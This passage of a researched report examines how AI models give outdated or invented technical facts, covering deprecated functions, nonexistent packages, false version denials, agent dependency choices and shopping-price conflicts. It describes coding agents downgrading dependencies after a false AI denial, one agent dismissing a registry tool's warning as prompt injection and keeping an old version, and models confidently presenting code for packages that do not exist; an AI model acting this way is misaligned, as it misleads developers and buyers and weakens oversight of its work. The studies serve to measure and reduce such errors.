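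In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models choose deprecated functions over their replacements. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement functions from eight Python libraries, then found 28,125 pieces of real code that used one or the other. They cut off each piece just before the call and had seven models write the next line. When a model used either function, it chose the deprecated one 25 to 38 percent of the time.

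The models' choice of function depended heavily on the surrounding code. They chose the deprecated function 70 to 90 percent of the time in code that had originally used it, compared with 9 to 18 percent in code that had used the replacement. A model continues the text it is given, so it tends to add more outdated code to an old project. The overall figure also depends on the mix of samples, about two-thirds of which were up to date. It excludes most completions, because the models used one of the two functions in only 9 to 23 percent of them.

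The most capable of those models was GPT-3.5. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer ones, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and list a function's inputs from memory. The benchmark compared stable functions, which stayed the same in every version covered, with evolving ones, which maintainers had added, removed or changed.

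| Model | Average score, stable functions | Average score, evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 |

The gap was wider for recent versions of a library, even in models whose stated cutoff came after the release of every version tested. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of code that used recent versions when the models were trained. This fits the earlier evidence that models' knowledge becomes sparse well before their stated cutoff.

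Telling the models which version the project used barely helped. In the PyTorch tests, accuracy on evolving functions changed by −0.1 to 1.6 points, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points when the models could reason first. The models evidently processed the version number but often lacked information about how that version differed.

When the models chose the wrong function, they usually chose another real function from the same library, and almost never one that existed only in a different version. Some of these answers may have been workable alternatives, because the benchmark accepted only the function in the original code. A function from the wrong version would often cause an error, but a real function that does something slightly different may run without one, so the model has no sign that it should look anything up. When Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 of the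 PyTorch tasks, the model never used it.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers also ask for things that don't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download on 270 such requests. Some asked for the theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible but nonexistent packages, settings or language features. The rest included misspelled package names and altered versions of familiar problems.

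The models produced ungrounded content, such as code for a nonexistent package, in response to 54 percent of the requests. They refused 31 percent and handled the rest acceptably in other ways, such as correcting a misspelling. This hallucination rate is a share of all the requests, so it isn't comparable with the rates from Artificial Analysis.

In 66 percent of the hallucinations, the model presented the result without a caveat. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, responded to a request for a nonexistent JavaScript package with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. It responded similarly to requests for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising invented names, probably because textbooks cover impossible algorithms but not invented packages.

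In another 19 percent of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist but wrote the code anyway. Models that hallucinated less tended to give this warning more often. It accompanied 29 percent of the hallucinations from the three best models and 4 percent of those from the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and later learn to act on it. That may be right, but the trend across all 17 models is weak (a correlation of −0.46, with p = 0.06), and the model that graded the answers agreed with human labels on the type of behaviour only 67 percent of the time.

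The hallucination rate also depended on how the request was worded. It was 64 percent for requests for internal documentation and about 44 percent for casual questions or questions from someone learning the language. An automated system that turns work tickets into prompts could therefore get worse answers than a person chatting with the same model.

The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, which suggests that they are rarely overcautious in general. This result is little evidence about false denials, however, because the solvable requests were not designed to include packages newer than the models' training data.

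Models also invent packages when the user hasn't suggested a name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. This is far below the rates in Dasu and colleagues' test, where the user supplied the false name, but 104 of the invented names appeared in all five models' answers.

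That repetition creates a security risk, because anyone can register an unused name and publish harmful code under it. A programmer who follows the chatbot's advice then installs that code. Churilov found that people had registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months, one of them with malware. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. Most invented names, however, only produce an error message.

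Churilov's earlier results counted some real packages as invented, an error much like a chatbot's false denial. He had checked names against lists compiled before the test, which lacked some newly registered packages. He had also misread some correct names, because the name a Python program uses to load a library can differ from the name of the package. Checking the live registries and correcting for such names lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

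### From a false denial to an older version

Suppose a project uses version 7 of actions/checkout, the component that three AI reviewers helped to downgrade in March 2026. An AI reviewer with training data that predates version 7 comments that this version does not exist. A coding agent, a program in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own, acts on the comment and changes the 7 to a 4. The project's tests pass because version 4 is real and still copies the code correctly. The project merges the change and loses any fixes made to actions/checkout since version 4.

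An outdated version that still works is harder to notice than a nonexistent one, which would have made the agent's installation fail.

There seems to be no public record of this whole chain happening without a person involved. The users who reported Bugbot's false denials recognised them as wrong, and a human developer proposed the downgrade in March. But there is good evidence for the separate steps. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set up automated workflows on GitHub. Both models chose outdated components in all 30 of their runs, such as version 4 of actions/checkout when 7.0.1 was current. In one case, after a checking tool reported newer versions, DeepSeek wrote that "v7 doesn't exist".

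Tests are also a poor safeguard against old versions with known vulnerabilities, because they check whether code works, and a vulnerable library usually does. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by coding agents and people. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for people. A fixed version was already available for 87 percent of the vulnerable versions agents chose.

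Fixing the versions agents chose required moving to a new major version 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for people. This is consistent with agents recalling versions from an older series, but the study did not examine why they chose them. It also did not match the tasks, and people may have opened more of their pull requests specifically to fix vulnerabilities, which would make their record look better.

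How often agents make such choices is uncertain. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3 percent of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new dependency, but Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions in 33,596 such pull requests. Either a small number of pull requests added many dependencies, or the two studies define an addition differently.

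### Checking the registry

The best-tested remedy is to check each version before the agent can use it. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, intercepts every attempt to write a manifest and looks up the latest release of each dependency in the registry. If the version is outdated or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the change and reports the problem to the agent. The researchers gave each agent 60 programming tasks, three times with YUL and three times without. The tasks did not mention dependencies, so the agents had to choose them. The table shows how many of the runs without YUL used an outdated version, excluding runs in which the agent did not use the expected package.

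| Source of the package | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The differences mostly come from the tools. In npm, for example, one command fetches the latest release, and the agents used it. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typed version numbers from memory. Even Opus 5.5, a recent model, was wrong every time it did this for GitHub Actions. It did better than DeepSeek on Maven because it usually checked the registry without being told to.

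With YUL installed, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it first chose an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection, much as Gemini 3 suspected that its search results were fake. DeepSeek usually updated anyway, but twice it kept the old version. Opus showed no such suspicion. Sharma and colleagues think this is because Claude Code, the program running Opus, instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user. That is plausible, but the two agents differed in both the model and the program, so the test can't separate their effects.

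A lookup can also go wrong when an agent does it itself. DeepSeek twice used a Java search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database component was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

YUL's rule that only the latest version is acceptable is too strict for many projects. Both agents sometimes chose an older release because the newer one would not work with the rest of the system. Sonatype estimates that always upgrading to the latest version takes about 314 hours of work per application. Sonatype has an interest in a high figure, but programmers do have to rewrite code when a library changes. Many outdated versions also have no known vulnerabilities, so the 29 and 39 percent are not rates of insecure code.

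An AI reviewer could query the package registry before commenting that a version does not exist. Churilov used two methods for each registry, repeated the check at least 12 hours later, and recorded the result as unknown if the methods disagreed. A reviewer could manage with only one query, as long as it treats a failed connection as "unknown" and not as proof that the version is missing. This check would probably have prevented the Bugbot errors, but nobody seems to have published a test of it in code review.

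Sonatype also tested lookups, using its own product. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano recommended nonexistent versions for 88.9 percent of 397 packages without Sonatype's database and 6.8 percent with access to it. The first figure is inflated because Sonatype chose more than half of the packages from those on which Nano had already failed. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 32.0 percent without the database. Sonatype did not report a result for Opus with the database, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model with good data beats a large one with the same data.

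A registry check can confirm that a package name exists, but the name may belong to the wrong package, or to someone who registered it to distribute malware. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended pywfm for reading files from an oscilloscope, when the real package of that name does something unrelated. In their test, 47 percent of the hallucinations involved installing or calling something that does not exist, which an automatic check could catch. Another 43 percent used only real code but made false claims about what it did, and a registry check cannot detect those.

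### Documentation, pinned versions and instruction files

A registry can show that version 2.3 of a library exists, but not how that version's functions work. Documentation for the exact version should help with this, though direct evidence is limited. Accuracy in *LibEvoBench* rose by 10 to 20 points when models received a description of the function they needed. But *LibEvoBench* had removed the function's name and inputs, so much of the gain may come from telling the model what the programmer wanted. A fair test would supply the full documentation for the right version and, separately, for a wrong one.

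Wang and colleagues tested a program that stepped in whenever a model began to write a deprecated function, substituted the replacement, and let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85 percent of such cases in the open models and worked better than adding a written instruction to use the replacement. However, someone has to keep the list of replacements up to date, and a project tied to an old version may need the old function.

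Many projects pin their dependencies, meaning the manifest names one exact version of each. Pinning prevents a new release from changing the program unexpectedly and lets reviewers see which version to look up. However, *LibEvoBench* found only tiny gains from stating the version, which shows that pinning does not give a model knowledge it lacks. If an agent pins an outdated version from memory, the project keeps that version until someone changes it.

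Programmers can also write instructions in a file that an agent reads before it starts work. Sharma and colleagues think that an instruction to add Rust packages only with the official command could prevent outdated choices in Rust, but they warn that an agent may ignore it. The file can also go out of date. The instruction "use version 4 of actions/checkout" was probably right when someone wrote it, but an agent will keep following it after version 7 comes out. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. An instruction to check the registry and report the result should stay valid longer than a list of version numbers, and a tool like YUL can enforce the check when the agent skips it.

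## Wrong hardware figures and the people who rely on them

A coding tool can look up a version number in a registry almost instantly, but hardware has no such central list. Each manufacturer publishes its own data sheets, usually as PDFs, and distributors copy some of the figures into catalogues that they may not update when the manufacturer makes a correction. One data sheet often covers a family of parts, and a revised part can keep its old name. A buyer who orders the wrong part gets no error message and finds out only when the parcel arrives or the assembled device doesn't work.

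### One relay board, two voltages

Suppose a company sells two versions of a relay board, an electrically operated switch that lets a small controller turn a pump on and off. The RB4-05 has a 5-volt coil and the RB4-12 has a 12-volt coil. (These boards are invented, but many real parts come in pairs like this.) A customer asks a chatbot what voltage the RB4 needs. If most online tutorials use the 5-volt board, the chatbot will probably answer "5 volts", which is right for only one version.

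If the customer owns the RB4-12, 5 volts is too weak to move the switch. Nothing breaks, but the customer may spend an evening looking for a fault in the wiring. The opposite mistake is worse, because the heat a coil produces rises with the square of the voltage:

P = V²/R

The 5-volt coil has a resistance of 70 ohms, so it gives off about 0.36 watts at its rated voltage. At 12 volts it gives off about 2.06 watts, nearly six times as much, and may burn out.

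Now suppose the company replaces the board's screw terminals with a plug and marks the change only by printing a "B" on the board. A chatbot that finds the current data sheet will describe the plug to a customer who owns the older version, even if the customer typed the full part number. The errors in these answers are hard to spot because every figure is true of some RB4.

Design errors are expensive for companies. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification*, cite industry data showing that the average project needs 2.9 rounds of circuit board redesign at about $44,000 each, or almost $128,000 per project. That total covers design errors of every kind, most of which probably have nothing to do with chatbots.

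### What tests on electronics have measured

An engineer can give a chatbot the data sheets instead of relying on its memory. Qiao and Dick tried this with GPT-5.4, asking it to check whether the components of a planned device would work together. Five data sheets came to about 223,000 tokens. Even with a list of criteria, GPT-5.4 left out several of the properties needed for the check, and it left out more as the researchers added data sheets.

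They suggest two reasons. Chatbot services often give the model only the passages of a long upload that seem relevant, and the figures for one compatibility check may be scattered across many pages. Models also make less use of information in the middle of a long text.

Their own system, DEVICES, first extracts the properties from the data sheets and stores each one with its units, its operating conditions and the variant it applies to. It then uses a plain description of the device to work out which components connect to each other. For each kind of connection, a fixed rule specifies which properties matter and how they must compare. Finally, the model writes a short program that fetches and compares the stored values, so it never has to reproduce a voltage itself.

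Qiao and Dick report that DEVICES was right in 97.5 percent of its compatibility checks on seven designs with 34 data sheets. That is a small sample, and they were testing their own system. DEVICES reads only text, so it can't handle parts such as the many voltage converters whose data sheets give efficiency as graphs. But it does store the variant with each value, which is needed in cases like the relay example.

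Current models are much worse at designing a whole circuit. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 real circuit boards, giving them each board's requirements and the components' data sheets. The researchers checked each design against electrical rules and then ran it in a circuit simulator. The best model had an overall pass rate of 8.15 percent.

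Qiu and colleagues argue that software tolerates repeated trial and error, whereas one misconnected power pin can destroy a board. Professional engineers can catch some of these errors in a simulator, as the benchmark does, but someone buying a replacement power supply usually can't. The low pass rate is also weak evidence of how often models misstate individual specifications, because a model can read every voltage correctly and still design a circuit that doesn't work.

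Models do well on narrower questions. *PCB-QA* (2026) asked 480 questions about eight open-source circuit boards, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 93 percent correctly when it received the design in a suitable format. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86 percent on questions about analog circuits in general.

None of these tests compares a chatbot's answer about the current limit of a named connector with the data sheet, though that would be closer to what a customer needs. The Cradlepoint router test did something similar, but it was tiny and dates from 2023, and AA-Omniscience has no separate category for electronics. The evidence on how often current chatbots give wrong figures for electronic parts is therefore weak.

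### Conflicting answers to shopping questions

In September 2026 Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published a test of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai asked each service 220 questions about products such as laptops, televisions and mattresses, repeated each question five times, and collected 8,794 responses.

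Product.ai found a repeatable factual conflict for 86 percent of the questions, meaning that answers contradicted each other on an easily checked detail. The rate was 97 percent for questions comparing two products and 75 percent for simple factual questions.

Cawley (2026) misread this result in *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time*. The 86 percent is the share of questions with a conflict, and each question had about 40 answers, so a conflict can arise even if most of them are right. In the study's own price check, 85 percent of the 913 answers with a price that Product.ai could verify matched the current listed price.

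A low error rate can produce this many conflicts. Suppose each of the eight versions gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and that answer has an independent 85 percent chance of being right. All eight would be right on 0.85⁸, or about 27 percent, of questions. The other 73 percent would contain a conflict, although only 15 percent of the answers are wrong. A comparison that needs one fact about each of two products depends on sixteen answers. All sixteen would be right only 7 percent of the time, so 93 percent of comparisons would contain a conflict.

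These results are close to the study's 75 and 97 percent, but the match may be partly luck. The 85 percent accuracy applies only to prices. Chatbots that read the same outdated page will also make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove an answer right. For example, most of the assistants in Search Engine World's test were out of date on Android.

Still, about 137 of the 913 prices (15 percent) were wrong, and Product.ai found a median error of $300. Cawley quotes its researchers as saying there was "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong." The published figures don't establish the cause, but errors that large could come from mixing up two models or configurations, since an outdated price for the right laptop would often be only slightly off.

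Product.ai also counted "costly errors". Gemini had the highest rate, 56 percent in its free version and 54 percent in its paid one. Claude's rate was 44 percent in the free version and 21 percent in the paid one, and the paid versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity had rates of 17 and 14 percent. The News International does not explain what made an error costly. Most of these rates are well above the 15 percent of prices that were wrong, so they probably include errors other than wrong prices or are percentages of a different total.

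Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools on news and found that two paid services answered more questions correctly than their free versions but also had higher error rates, because they tended to give a definite wrong answer instead of declining.

Product.ai has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need checking, and it chose the questions and defined what counted as a conflict. The price figure is the most useful part of the study because it checks answers against a source outside the chatbots. But it covers only about a tenth of the responses and does not include a separate error rate for technical specifications.

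### Why two chatbots give different prices

Another company, BeSeenByAI, which helps businesses appear in chatbots' answers, looked more closely at the causes of conflicts by examining 1,101 pricing pages. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), about a third of the pages showed no price to an automated reader. Around four in ten of the companies behind these pages withheld prices deliberately, for example because they depend on a sales call. Most of the other pages contained no usable price. On a smaller share, the price appeared only after the page ran a script, which a basic automated reader doesn't do.

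BeSeenByAI took 136 websites with no visible price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search turned on, what each brand charged. The chatbots gave a price in 78.5 percent of their responses. These prices may have been right, since review sites and other pages may list them. About a third of the answers did not cite the brand's own website.

Where the researchers could compare the answers, the assistants gave different prices for 39 percent of the sites. A hand check of all 38 conflicts found the following:

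| Cause of the conflict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prices for different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong price for the right company | 10 |
| A price for another business with the same name | 6 |
| Prices that were effectively the same | 4 |
| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Only 10 of the 38 were wrong figures in the strict sense. The six cases involving another business were misread identifiers. In the largest group, as with the relay board, two answers differ because each applies to a different variant. An assistant that gives the monthly price without mentioning the cheaper annual plan has not stated anything false, but the customer may still pay too much.

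The assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often when the price was clearly visible. This suggests that clear official pages help, although the websites with visible prices may differ in other ways. The test was run only once, its control group had only 50 pages, and the references to plans and seats suggest that many of the products were software subscriptions. BeSeenByAI also sells help with the problem it describes. Its co-founder, Ben Pines, puts the responsibility on brands and advises them to make sure chatbots can read their pricing pages.

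### How far shoppers trust the answers

In June 2026 Motor1 reported on a TikTok video in *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out*. A worker at AutoZone, an American chain of car parts shops, had told a customer that the shop did not carry a certain product. The customer left and came back a few minutes later to tell the worker that "AI told him we DO stock it". The headline describes the product as sold out, which is a different claim.

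The story rests on one employee's account, and the article includes no response from the customer or AutoZone. The article doesn't name the product or quote the chatbot, so the chatbot may have been right about the chain and wrong about that branch. The story only shows how a customer can trust a chatbot over a person who works in the shop. A commenter who works in a paint department described customers asking for colour names and numbers that ChatGPT had made up. That would be false acceptance, but this anecdote is also unconfirmed.

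Survey results are mixed on how often shoppers trust AI recommendations without checking them. Business Journal Daily covered a Product.ai survey in which 43 percent of American online shoppers had used an AI assistant to research a purchase in the past 90 days. Of those who use AI, 86 percent said they check its recommendation against another source before they buy. But TechCentral.ie's *Two thirds of Gen Z e-shoppers can’t do without AI* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 American and British consumers in which 64 percent of Gen Z shoppers followed an AI tool's suggestion without verifying its source.

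Both results can be true. A shopper may read customer reviews of a recommended phone without looking at the chatbot's sources. The polls also covered different age groups, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Neither survey tested whether the checks caught any errors, and reading reviews of a relay board is unlikely to reveal that the chatbot gave the voltage of a related board.

Product.ai also asked how much people would spend on an AI-recommended product without consulting another source. About 42 percent set the limit below $25, and only 5 percent would go above $500. Such limits make sense when a buyer can lose only the purchase price. But the price of a hardware part is a poor guide to how carefully to check it, because a $15 power supply with the wrong voltage can ruin an expensive device.

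In a survey covered by EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility*, 22 percent of American consumers who shop with AI said they use it to understand technical specifications. Half of them had decided against buying something because an AI assistant raised concerns. The survey did not measure whether the concerns were justified, but it suggests that a false denial could cost a manufacturer sales just after a launch, when models are least likely to have information about the product.

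Shoppers who notice an error tend to blame the service. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study, published in August 2026, in which people who saw incorrect advice from a shopping assistant felt much more strongly that it had failed to meet their expectations. The results suggest that lost trust, more than the error itself, may determine whether people keep using the assistant or buy the product. Companies may therefore have a reason to reduce visible errors, but a wrong voltage that looks plausible won't disappoint customers until the part fails.

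Confident wording probably makes errors harder to notice. Columbia Journalism Review warns that chatbots' authoritative tone makes it hard for users to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its test used news questions and did not measure how readers reacted. Chatbots' expressions of doubt could help if they were less confident when wrong, as GPT-5 was when it recommended software versions from memory. But confidence scores became less reliable after a web search, so a chatbot's confident tone is not a good reason for a shopper to skip checking.

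### Checks before buying

Pines advises shoppers to ask the chatbot where it got a price, open that page, and look for the price on the brand's own site. BeSeenByAI did not test whether people who do this make better purchases, but the advice is reasonable given how many answers did not cite the brand's site. Opening the page is important because a real link can accompany a figure for the wrong product, as in Bing's answer about the 9950X3D.

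For hardware, the next step is to match the full part number, including any suffix, against the label on the part and the heading of the right column in the data sheet. If the label shows a revision letter, that has to match too. The relay example shows why, and so does BeSeenByAI's hand check, in which the most common cause of conflicts was different plans or billing periods. Sharma and colleagues' YUL tool showed that automatic lookup works well for software versions, but that result doesn't measure how well people match part numbers by eye.

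The most direct evidence supports checking the figure against the manufacturer's data sheet, though that evidence covers only automated checks. DEVICES did this with high accuracy by extracting each property separately and using an ordinary program to compare them. A buyer can do something similar by looking up the supply voltage and connector in the data sheet and comparing them with the device by hand. Uploading several complete data sheets and asking whether everything is compatible is riskier, because GPT-5.4 left out necessary properties when it worked that way.

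Dakota Nunley, Product.ai's head of search product, recommends asking several chatbots or visiting the manufacturer's website. The website is the better choice if it lists the specification. Asking a second chatbot is quick, and differing answers are a good reason to look further, but two chatbots can repeat the same outdated page.

If a chatbot denies that a product exists, the user should search for the exact name on the manufacturer's site before believing the chatbot. In tests, search greatly improved answers about events after a model's training cutoff, so it may help here too, but the tests did not measure how often it corrects a false denial about a product. If the site doesn't list the product, the name may be wrong or the company may have removed an old page. Someone who has the part can send the manufacturer a photo of the label.
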